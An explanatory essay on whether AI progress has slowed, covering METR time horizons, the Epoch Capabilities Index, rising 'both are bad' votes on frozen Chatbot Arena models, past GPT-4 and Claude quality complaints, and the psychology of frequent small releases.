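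If every human completion time were twice too long, correcting the error would halve all the time horizons without changing the doubling time. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time, and the long tasks have the least reliable timings. The measured pace up to GPT-5 is therefore more reliable than the measured pace in 2026.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and got mixed results on the rest. Two programmers with equally long jobs could therefore form opposite opinions of it. METR replies that the 80% horizon, although much shorter, has grown at a similar rate. Benjamin Todd's spring 2026 review, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 hours for 50% success but only one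 hour for 80%. Todd found the model on trend or slightly below at the 80% standard, so its apparent leap came partly from tasks it could do only some of the time.

The last common complaint, which Naam makes about benchmarks in general, is that the tasks are tidier than real work. METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. It responds that other fields show similar exponential trends from different starting points. This supports using the time horizon to judge the pace of improvement, but not to predict which jobs a model can do.

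### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is designed to solve the problem of short-lived tests by linking dozens of them. Suppose GPT-4 and o1 were both scored on an old test, and o1 and Claude Fable 5 were both scored on a newer one. We can use o1 as the link to estimate how far GPT-4 is behind Fable 5, even if they were never scored on the same test. The index does this for many models at once, using the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the example above. It estimates the ability of each model, the difficulty of each test and how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

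The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. On this scale the original GPT-4 scores 126, o3 147 and Fable 5 162. In an analysis of data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with six points a year for the earlier models without reasoning.

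There was one lull, soon after GPT-5. The record was 150.0 on 7 August 2025, rose to 150.3 with GPT-5 Pro in October, and didn't reach 153.1 until 18 November, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1, also released that month, scored slightly lower than GPT-5. By this measure, someone who said in early November that the best models had hardly improved since the summer was right. The record then rose by more than eight points in just over five months, and by April 2026 it was above the trend line.

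Another gap opened after Fable 5 set the record on 9 June 2026. No model in the data had beaten it by the end of August, when the trend line was almost three points higher. That isn't yet a slowdown, because an earlier record stood for 104 days, from December 2024 to March 2025, and the data end two days before GPT-6 Astra came out. Epoch AI projected about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so a new record below 164 at that point would have suggested that the trend had broken.

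The index tracks the best model available, which most people don't use. In May 2026, OpenAI's fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 144 and the full GPT-5.5 scored 159, a gap equal to about a year of progress. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 14 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so fast models had also improved, but by only about ten points a year.

### Whether progress really sped up in 2024

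Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the change to April 2024, when the index began to grow 90% faster, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October of that year. Reasoning models may have caused the acceleration even though OpenAI didn't release the first one until September, because the scores are too noisy to date the change to the month.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked this more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including one with a constant rate of improvement, to the data available at a given date and predicted scores over the next six months, then repeated this for later dates. On three of four measures (the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from separate lines for models with and without reasoning, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

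The conclusions held when progress was compared day by day, using a straight line drawn from each record to the next. This version of the analysis was meant to rule out more frequent releases as the explanation, since a new record every month can look like faster progress than one every year.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI accepts that the speed-up may not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, which developers have focused on. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

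A deeper worry is that the tests changed at the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Similarly, METR's easiest tasks are single short actions, while most of the rest require many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look like a sudden acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

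If that is what happened, the index and the time horizon don't independently confirm each other, and some of the acceleration is an illusion. That wouldn't mean progress had slowed, because removing the acceleration leaves roughly the old pace. For someone who needs all ten steps done, the rise from 35% to 60% is real however the underlying ability changed.

The choice of tests can also change how much progress a single model appears to show. Todd reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks. Todd thought Mythos might have been a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

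### What "steady" and "slowing" mean

People looking at the same results can disagree about whether progress is slowing because they measure it on different scales. METR's original estimates for the three GPT generations support at least four descriptions of the pace of progress.

| Way of measuring the step | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | How the later step compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes added to the horizon | 5 | 132 | 25 times larger |
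| Multiple of the old horizon | 36 | 25 | About 30% smaller |
| Number of doublings | 5.2 | 4.6 | About 10% smaller |
| Months per doubling | 6.6 | 6.2 | Slightly faster |

All four rows are correct. The two that make GPT-5 look like a smaller step don't account for how long each step took. The first row makes almost any exponential trend look like a sudden surge, because each doubling adds more minutes than all the previous doublings combined.

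On a graph with minutes on the vertical axis, the curve is nearly flat for years and then shoots upwards. If each equal distance on the axis stands for a doubling instead, the same data form a roughly straight line. "Steady" might mean that the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, or that it always takes the same time to double. A horizon that rose from one hour to three, five and seven over successive years would be steady in hours, but its yearly growth would fall from 200% to 67% to 40%. People could reasonably describe that as either constant progress or a sharp slowdown.

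The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon show similar progress, although the index rises in a shallow straight line, by 14 points a year, and the horizon rises in a steep curve, doubling every few months. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the revised time horizon doubled about six times, or about four points per doubling. From o3 to GPT-5, the index rose by between three and four points per doubling. The match is loose, since Opus 4.5 has the same index score as GPT-5 but a time horizon about 50% longer.

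Nobody knows whether Epoch AI's difficulty scale or the time a task takes a person is closer to measuring capability. A programming problem that is one step harder may double the time a person needs rather than add a fixed number of minutes. If so, a model that improves by one step every few months is improving at a constant rate in difficulty and exponentially in human hours. Someone who pays programmers by the hour has good reason to care about the hours. The difficulty scale may be more useful for judging how much cleverer the model has become, but the size of a step depends on the formula that Epoch AI chose, and another formula could turn the straight line into a curve.

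A claim that AI has slowed therefore needs to use the same scale for the earlier and later periods. People can easily switch scales by accident, for example by remembering GPT-4 as 36 times better than its predecessor and describing GPT-5 as an hour better than o3.

### Google DeepMind's internal index

The most recent evidence from inside a developer is ambiguous in the same way. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

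DeepMind used "steady" to reassure people who feared that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. The finding also counts against the view that progress has stopped. However, outsiders can rarely check a company's internal index, and it measures that company's progress better than the field's. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Argon entered Artificial Analysis's public index in ninth place, so a model can beat its developer's own trend and still be well behind its rivals.

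DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a month later in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two accounts could both be true if each gain took more effort than the last and AI supplied the extra effort. The shrinking-gains argument would then be right about the effort behind each improvement, even though improvements kept coming at the same rate.

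## Whether people judge unchanged models more harshly over time

To find out whether people have become harder to please, researchers need a model that stays the same and people who judge it over many months without knowing which model it is. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on more than a million such judgements from the public records of Chatbot Arena, now called the Arena. They found that people's judgements of unchanged models became harsher within months.

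### How the voting worked

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS ran at the time, typed a request and got answers from two models side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The site chose the models. Visitors could then vote for either answer, call it a tie, or reject both by choosing "both are bad". The site revealed the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations couldn't affect it.

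Visitors who vote for A, B or a tie are comparing the two answers with each other, while those who vote "both are bad" are comparing them with what they consider acceptable. Someone whose standards rise will vote "both are bad" more often, even if the answers are as good as before.

LMSYS published a log of nearly 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were *frozen*, meaning they do not change after release. Some were dated versions that a company promises not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, the GPT-4 of March 2023. Others were open-weight models published as a single file. The researchers left out votes on models with names such as gemini-pro, because a company can reassign such a name to a newer model without telling anyone.

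The site rated models on the Elo scale. A model rated Δ points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), where a tie counts as half a win, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The average model on the site in August 2024 was rated 245 points above the average model of May 2023, which gives it an expected score of about 80%, or 78% after allowing for the spread of ratings in each month. Four-fifths of the answers in August 2024 came from models rated above every model on the site in May 2023.

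Visitors still rejected both answers about as often as before, in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. This alone doesn't show that their standards had risen, since they might have been asking the better models harder questions.

### Comparing each pair with itself

Overall shares can also mislead because the site kept changing which models it showed. Suppose voters reject both answers from one pair of models 10% of the time and from a weaker pair 30% of the time, and the site shows each pair equally often. The overall share is 20%. Two months later, the rates are 14% and 34%, but the site now shows the stronger pair 90% of the time. The overall share has fallen to 16%, even though voters have become harsher about both pairs.

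The researchers avoided this by giving each of the 2,231 pairs its own starting level and estimating only the change from there:

share of "both are bad" votes = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own baseline, which accounts for anything constant about them, including how good they are. The slope β therefore measures how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. It was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with a mean of 17.1%. The standard error was 0.18, so the true slope is probably between about 1.4 and 2.1. For 2024 alone, the slope was 1.91.

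The pace is less certain than this range suggests, though the direction is much clearer. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair that the site showed for only about two months, so the long trend combines many short histories. When the researchers estimated each month separately instead of fitting a straight line, verdicts on the same pairs were 17.8 points harsher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 1.2 points a month. For pairs that lasted at least six months, verdicts grew harsher by 1.1 points a month.

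Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, so their early and late votes can be compared directly without a regression. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%, with a little over five months between the typical early and late vote. Some pairs included small open-weight models, and one was GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, two of the strongest models of 2023.

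If each pair had been equally likely to rise or fall, all fourteen would rise about once in 16,000 tries. But that calculation assumes the pairs moved independently, and a change across the whole site could have moved them together. That change could have been higher standards, but it could also have been harder questions or a redesigned page.

### How verdicts can change while the ranking holds

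Chen and colleagues describe a vote with three quantities: the quality the voter sees in each answer, *q*ₐ and *q*_b, and the lowest quality the voter will accept, *r*. The voter rejects both answers if the better one is below *r* (max(*q*ₐ, *q*_b) < *r*). Otherwise the voter picks the better answer, leaving ties aside.

Suppose a voter would give A's answer 7 out of 10 and B's answer 6, and accepts any score of 5 or more. The voter picks A. If the voter later accepts only scores of 8 or more, they vote "both are bad" on the same two answers. They still think A's answer is better, but their vote no longer records that.

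Over many votes, the stronger model can keep its lead even as people reject more and more answers. For example, model A could still give the better answer in 60 of 90 comparisons.

| | Lenient voters | Strict voters |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 15 | 30 |
| A wins | 50 | 40 |
| B wins | 25 | 20 |
| A's share of decisive votes | 67% | 67% |

Strict voters reject twice as many pairs of answers, but A's share of the decisive votes, those for one answer over the other, stays the same. That happens only because A was better in two-thirds of the 15 comparisons that dropped out, the same proportion as in the rest. If B had won most of those 15, A's share would have risen, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The researchers expected a stable ranking because of an old finding in psychology that people can choose the better of two things in front of them without holding any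 standard in mind.

The votes of 2024 fit this expectation. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the year to mid-August, almost entirely because the share of decisive votes fell, while ties stayed level. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the decisive votes throughout, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the whole change.

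The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share dropped by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when the site had few voters and a small set of early models, and never fully recovered. The claim that rankings stay steady while people's verdicts change therefore depends on the 2024 data.

The flat share in 2024 rules out some more mundane explanations. Careless voting would have moved the stronger model's share towards 50%, and the share would also have fallen if only the stronger model in each pair had got worse. But it could have stayed flat if both models had got worse together or if every question had become harder.

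### Harder questions, altered models and a redesigned page

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on parts of the data where these other causes should have had less effect, or with statistical controls for them.

| Votes or method | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Controlling for language, subject and difficulty of the request | 1.63 |
| Easy requests in English, with no follow-up | 1.30 |
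| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Without the last week, when traffic surged | 1.56 |

Across 28 such checks, the estimate was always positive, from 0.97 to 2.61, and statistically significant in all but one.

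The most obvious alternative explanation is that people asked harder questions over time, since they do learn to ask more of AI. The log doesn't contain the requests themselves, but it records their language and length, whether they involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. LMSYS had a single language model assign all the tags afterwards by the same written rules, so a tag means the same thing for a 2023 request as for a 2024 one. Accounting for all these differences between requests hardly changed the result, which also held separately in each of the seven most common languages.

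But the tags are crude. Two requests tagged as complex can differ enormously, and the tags and other recorded details of the request and conversation together explain only about 2% of the variation in verdicts on a given pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features of the requests could erase the trend if they raised the explained share to about 23%, assuming they were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. That seems unlikely but possible. The best direct check would use identical requests. The closest match in the log is the set of requests flagged as very common, which gave a similar estimate of 1.61, but its standard error of 0.96 is too large to settle the question.

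The company running a model can also change its instructions or settings without changing the model itself. The researchers checked for this by tracking answer length, which often shifts with a new instruction or output limit. Only eight of 40 long-running models passed a strict test of stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, for instance, grew about 6% longer each month. Verdicts on the stable models also grew harsher, but by 1.16 points a month, compared with 1.71 overall. The gap may mean nothing, because the stable models also come from different periods, but it could also mean that changes in settings account for part of the overall rise.

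Even a dated model name may not always refer to the same version. According to Nanonets, a software company, developers noticed in May 2025 that requests for a Gemini model dated 25 March were going to a version dated 6 May. The Arena votes had ended by then, and the dated models in the strictest check came only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The redesigned page is the easiest explanation to rule out. LMSYS published the page's code, so the researchers could date all 56 changes to it. At the eleven major changes, the share of "both are bad" votes moved by an average of 1.6 percentage points in either direction, the same as on comparison dates with no major change. The only two shifts too large to attribute to chance were both decreases.

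### The same voters and the newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because the raters change. The first buyers of a gadget tend to be enthusiasts, and later buyers are less impressed. If this had happened on Chatbot Arena, stricter voters would have joined while individual voters kept their standards.

Chen and colleagues tracked voters by a coded form of their network address. Among the 24,508 addresses whose votes spanned at least a month, verdicts on the same pairs grew harsher by 1.90 points a month. A smaller group judged the same pair again more than a month later, and their verdicts grew harsher by 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68. Colleagues in an office may share an address, but turnover among them is unlikely to explain such a regular rise, so individuals probably did become harsher.

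Newcomers were stricter too. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair of models. First votes in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to do so than those in May 2023. This counts against the idea that people merely learned to use the fourth button, since first-time voters had no practice on the site. They must have brought their standards from elsewhere, presumably from ChatGPT or another chatbot, although later arrivals may also have been different sorts of people.

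In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than those who had voted less. But people were no harsher after the site happened to show them a strong model in a single vote, and by one estimate they were slightly kinder. This fits adaptation-level theory, in which one more experience barely moves a standard built on many.

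On Chatbot Arena, verdicts on the same models were 6.5 points harsher after seven months. This is evidence against an important objection to the shifting-baseline view, that people's standards for the weather took years to move, which is too slow to explain the disappointment with GPT-5.

They also suggest that people's standards can rise about as fast as the models improve. If standards rose more slowly, people should reject fewer answers as models get better, but the share of rejections across the whole site ended almost where it started. Rejections don't show whether people notice progress, though, because a visitor could press "both are bad" and still think AI had improved a great deal since last year.

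### Using frozen models to correct the drift

Of the eighteen unchanged models that people judged most often, seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A company that watched only its own model's ratings could have wrongly concluded that the model was getting worse.

To correct for harsher judging, a company can measure how verdicts on other unchanged models shifted over the same months and subtract that shift. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 24% in July. If the rejection rate for pairs of other unchanged models also rose nine points, the corrected July figure is still 15%, and there is no sign that the model got worse. If that rate rose only four points, five points remain unexplained, and the company should look for a fault.

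Chen and colleagues tested this on each of the eighteen models, using only pairs that didn't include that model. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still showed a significant rise and one showed a significant fall, so the correction worked well but not perfectly.

The subtraction's success is strong evidence against many companies having separately weakened their models, because they are unlikely to have all done so at the same rate. It is much weaker evidence about whether voters or questions changed. If everyone had started asking harder questions, verdicts on the reference models would also have grown harsher, and the same subtraction would have removed the drift. A stricter version would show people saved answers to fixed questions, so that only the judges could change.

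Developers who train models on people's ratings have a related problem. Someone who marked an answer "acceptable" in 2023 was probably applying a lower standard than someone who used the same label in 2024, so the ratings from the two years aren't directly comparable. A company needs to correct for this if it wants to measure whether a model has changed, because that requires a fixed standard. But if it wants to satisfy customers, it has to meet the standard they hold now.

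### Higher standards or closer scrutiny

Voters may become harsher because they demand more from an answer, which raises *r* in the formula, or because they notice more of its flaws, which lowers *q*. Chen and colleagues call both "pickier" and can't separate them, because both produce the same vote.

People had proposed the second explanation long before the study. In July 2023, when many users thought GPT-4 was declining, OpenAI's Peter Welinder replied that the company made each version smarter than the last. He hypothesized, as quoted by Nanonets, that "when you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before". Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, also thought people were probably seeing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

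The difference affects whether the complaints are fair. A lawyer might accept a chatbot's summary one year and reject an equally good one the next. If the lawyer rejects it because a rival chatbot's summary is better, the lawyer's standard has risen. But if the lawyer has since learned to check the citations and rejects it for that reason, accepting the first summary was a mistake. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could plant known errors in saved answers and test whether experienced users find more of them.

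The log also doesn't record which other AI systems each voter had used. The average rating of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line over time, with a correlation of 0.99, so the harsher verdicts could be a response to better models or to anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as news coverage of AI's mistakes. Only an experiment can settle this. One design would give some people a strong model and others a weak one for a few weeks, then ask both groups to rate the same saved answers.

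The voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so they are probably more enthusiastic and more critical than most ChatGPT users. The votes end on 14 August 2024, four weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning model and almost a year before GPT-5. The votes make it plausible that rising standards contributed to the disappointment with GPT-5, but nobody has shown that standards kept rising until its release.

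### GPT-4 in the summer of 2023

Sometimes the complaints are right. The best-known evidence from 2023 comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen of Stanford University and two colleagues gave identical questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023).

| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
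| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answer questions that need several facts from Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The code results show that a change in behaviour can easily look like a loss of ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the code from running. Without them, its code was better than the March version's. The large gain on Wikipedia questions was also partly due to format, because the test software couldn't read many of the March version's replies.

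The prime-number result caused the most alarm and argument. In the first version of the paper, every number in the test was prime, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that a model that always answers "yes" would get full marks on such a test. It also described a test on 500 numbers that weren't prime, in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". It argued that neither version could really do the task.

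The later version of the paper used 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and the March version of the model still scored 84%. The two results can be reconciled because the tests used different kinds of non-primes. AI as Normal Technology had chosen numbers with no factor below 30, which are hard to tell from primes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random, so more than half would have been even and easy to rule out. Part of the March version's success probably came from these even numbers.

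The model's behavior had still changed. The prompt told it to think step by step, and the March version did, writing 638 characters on average. The June version wrote about four, usually just "No". Without the instruction to reason, the March version had scored only 59.6%. OpenAI hadn't necessarily made the model less capable, but a prompt that worked for a user in March could fail in June. AI as Normal Technology concedes that, to that user, a change in behavior can feel much the same as a loss of capability.

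The test compared two dated versions, so it shows that the product called "GPT-4" changed, but it can't show that either version deteriorated. On Chatbot Arena, the March and June versions were separate models that stayed the same, and people still judged them more harshly over time. A ChatGPT user in the summer of 2023 could have been right that the product had changed and also have become harder to please.

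### Claude in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 many programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude models were writing worse code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company found three bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted some answers, and the third interfered with how the system chose each next word. The bugs overlapped and affected different models on different hardware, so the reports were a confusing mix.

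Some users got many bad answers while others got none. According to Nanonets, roughly 30% of Claude Code users were affected at the peak, and the routing fault tended to hit the same people repeatedly. Two programmers could therefore give accurate but opposite accounts of the same model.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed the problems until large numbers of users complained. The company denied that it ever reduces quality because of high demand. Outsiders can't easily verify this denial, but the company's account confirms that users had noticed real problems.

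It happened again in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. Claude carried on working but lost track of why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
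- On 16 April it told the model to keep most final answers under 100 words. One of its tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The models hadn't changed, and programmers who used them through the API were unaffected. A researcher who tested them through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that users were imagining the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

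Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it deliberately lowered the default reasoning setting to medium after its own tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers at that level. The company announced the change inside the program and let people undo it, but most kept the default and so got less reasoning.

Anthropic also admits that the first reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and that its tests didn't reproduce the faults. Rising standards do harm here, because a company that always receives complaints about decline can easily dismiss the true ones. Users helped Anthropic find the causes by sending specific examples that others could reproduce.

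### Complaints about Gemini in late 2026

Users made similar complaints about Google's Gemini in autumn 2026, and nobody has confirmed a cause. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll by the technology site Android Authority with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% of respondents thought Gemini had become worse in recent months, just under 20% disagreed, and 14.6% weren't sure. Readers chose whether to vote, and those unhappy with Gemini had more reason to, so the poll can't show how common the view is among Gemini's users.

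One reader last thought Gemini competitive in December 2025 and now uses Claude Code every day, calling it "miles ahead." That complaint would make sense even if Gemini had not changed. Another reader estimated that Gemini's answers had become about five times less comprehensive. This is a claim about Gemini itself, and anyone with saved conversations could check it by sending the same requests again.

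The speed of a decline can also help identify its cause. The drift on Chatbot Arena amounted to about one extra rejection in every 58 votes each month, too little for one person to notice from week to week. If many users suddenly report the same new fault within a few days, a change in the product is the more likely cause. A vague sense that a model has become worse since last winter could come from either harsher judgment or a change in the product.

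## Whether many small releases hide progress that one large release would show

OpenAI now releases a full-size model about every eight weeks. A simple calculation suggests that if the company instead released two years of improvements at once, people would be more impressed on release day, but not necessarily over the long run.

### One step or twenty-four

Suppose the quality of AI rises by 100 points in 24 months, and a user's reference point, the quality they have come to expect, closes 20% of the remaining gap each month. At that rate, half of any gap disappears in about three months. The 20% is invented, but adjustment over months rather than minutes is consistent with the Arena votes, where Chen and colleagues found that voters did not judge more harshly right after seeing a strong model.

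If all 100 points arrive in one release, the user has a model 100 points better than they are used to. A month later the gap is 80 points, then 64, then 51. After seven months it is 21.

If the company instead releases a 4.17-point improvement every month, the gap starts at 4.17 points. A month later, 80% of that gap remains and the next release adds 4.17, bringing it to 7.5. The gap grows more slowly each month because it shrinks by a fifth between releases, and a fifth of a larger gap is more points. It levels off at about 21 points, where the monthly loss equals the monthly improvement (4.17 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 21).

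The monthly releases never feel even a quarter as big as the single one, but the gaps the user feels each month add up to the same total. The user feels each point of improvement fully in the month it arrives, 80% of it the next month, 64% the month after, and so on. Those fractions add up to five, so 100 points come to 500 however the company divides them.

| Releases over 24 months | Points per release | Largest gap | All monthly gaps added up |
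|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| One a year | 50 | 53 | 500 |
| One every four months | 16.7 | 28 | 500 |
| One every two months | 8.3 | 23 | 500 |
| One a month | 4.17 | 21 | 500 |

OpenAI went from almost yearly releases before GPT-4 to one about every four months before GPT-5. In this example, this roughly halves the biggest surprise a user can expect. The later change from four months to two lowers it by less than a fifth. If frequent releases have made AI feel duller, most of the effect should have come before GPT-5.

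The user who waits for the single release also feels no progress for two years, and in month 23 would reasonably say that AI had stalled. If the user with monthly releases can notice a gap of about 20 points, they almost always have a model that feels better than what they are used to.

### Gaps too small to notice, and gains worth splitting

How much progress small releases hide depends on the smallest gap people can notice, which nobody seems to have measured for chatbots. Suppose people don't notice a gap of less than 25 points. With monthly releases the gap never reaches 25, so the user notices no improvement in two years, while with a single release it stays above 25 for seven months. But if people can notice a gap of 15 points, the monthly releases hide only a little more progress than the single one.

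People may also feel each extra point less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler used this idea in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985). According to AcaWiki's summary, he assumed that people respond more to changes than to absolute levels, and that each further gain adds less pleasure. Several small gains should therefore please people more than one gain of the same total size, so Thaler advised separating them.

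He tested this on 87 students. Most of them thought that a man who won $50 in one lottery and $25 in another would be happier than a man who won $75 in a single lottery.

In the example, suppose the perceived size of a gap grows with its square root, so a gap four times as large feels only twice as large.

| What the user feels | One release | Monthly releases |
|---|---|---|
| Every point of the gap | 500 | 500 |
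| Only gaps of at least 15 points | 433 | 386 |
| Only gaps of at least 25 points | 395 | 0 |
| The square root of the gap | 95 | 137 |

The square roots are on their own scale, so 95 should be compared only with 137. On that scale, the monthly releases are about 45% ahead.

People might miss very small gains and also be less impressed by each extra point of a very large one. If so, progress would look most impressive when each release is just big enough for people to notice.

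Thaler gave sellers the opposite advice about losses, which was to combine them or cancel them against a larger gain. Frequent releases spread losses out instead, because each one tends to bring a small loss along with its improvements. A familiar model disappears from the menu, or a prompt that used to work needs rewriting. A user who goes through this every few months may remember the nuisance better than the improvement.

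### Gradual changes in photographs

Psychologists have shown that people can miss slow changes even when they are looking for them. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) asked people to find what was changing in a photograph. Over 12 seconds, an object such as a chimney faded in or out, or part of the scene changed colour.

| How the picture changed | Found the object | Found the colour |
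|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Across a quarter-second blank screen | 57% | 41% |

People who saw only one picture and guessed what might change were right 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours, so some of the successes were probably lucky guesses.

The gap between 97% and 64% is weaker evidence that small releases hide progress than it seems, because an instant swap between pictures has few equivalents in AI. Someone would have to put the same question to the old and new models and read the answers together. Most people compare the new model with their memory of the old one, even after a large release. That is closer to the blank screen, where the results are mixed. People missed more colour changes when they were gradual, but found objects about equally often either way.

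The changes in the photographs also weren't improvements, and nobody had a use for the chimney. But a person who has waited years for a chatbot that can fill in a tax form may notice when it works, even if the release is small.

Simons and colleagues suspected that people who watched the slow changes didn't try to memorise the picture because they expected to notice any change. One participant in a pilot study avoided this problem by studying the photograph at the start, closing their eyes until the film ended, and then looking for differences. An AI user could do something similar by saving some answers, ignoring new releases for a year, and then asking the same questions again.

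### Upgrades that people don't compare

Research on phones and apps suggests that people often don't compare a new product with what they are used to, contrary to what the shifting-baseline view assumes. *Comparison neglect in upgrade decisions* (Sela and LeBoeuf, 2017) reports five experiments on whether people would upgrade. People were less likely to want the new product when they were prompted to compare it with the one they already owned.

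*Yearning for a new phone?* (Martinovich, 2016) describes experiments with more than 1,000 smartphone users aged 18 to 78. In one experiment, 95% agreed that it was important to compare an upgrade with their current product, yet most still chose the upgrade when they saw the features of both side by side. In *The urge to upgrade* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016), LeBoeuf explains that people look at the new product's features and forget that their current product already has some of them.

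This makes people overrate a new release, the opposite of what the shifting-baseline view predicts. If the effect carries over to AI, a company could benefit from giving each small improvement its own name and announcement, but not from silent updates like most of the ones OpenAI made to GPT-4o.

The effect vanished when the researchers described the same decision as a choice between two products instead of an upgrade. That may help explain why people judged GPT-5 more harshly than they usually judge a new phone. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and o3 from the menu, which gave users an urgent reason to think about what they had lost, so many of them were in effect comparing two products.

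But the experiments measured whether people wanted to upgrade, and someone can want the latest phone even if they think it is barely better than the last one.

### Software that improves in instalments

Only one line of research has varied the timing of improvements while keeping the final product the same. In *Keeping Software Users on Board* (2015), Amirpur, Fleischmann and colleagues asked 90 people, nearly all students, to format a text for 20 minutes in a simple word processor. Everyone ended up with the same four features, for changing font, size, style and alignment. Participants then rated the program from 1 to 7, and the researchers analysed the answers of 85.

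| When the features arrived | Satisfaction | Intention to keep using it |
|---|---|---|
| All four at the start | 4.71 | 5.66 |
| One at the start, three after 10 minutes | 5.32 | 6.17 |
| One at the start, then one every 5 minutes | 5.05 | 5.91 |

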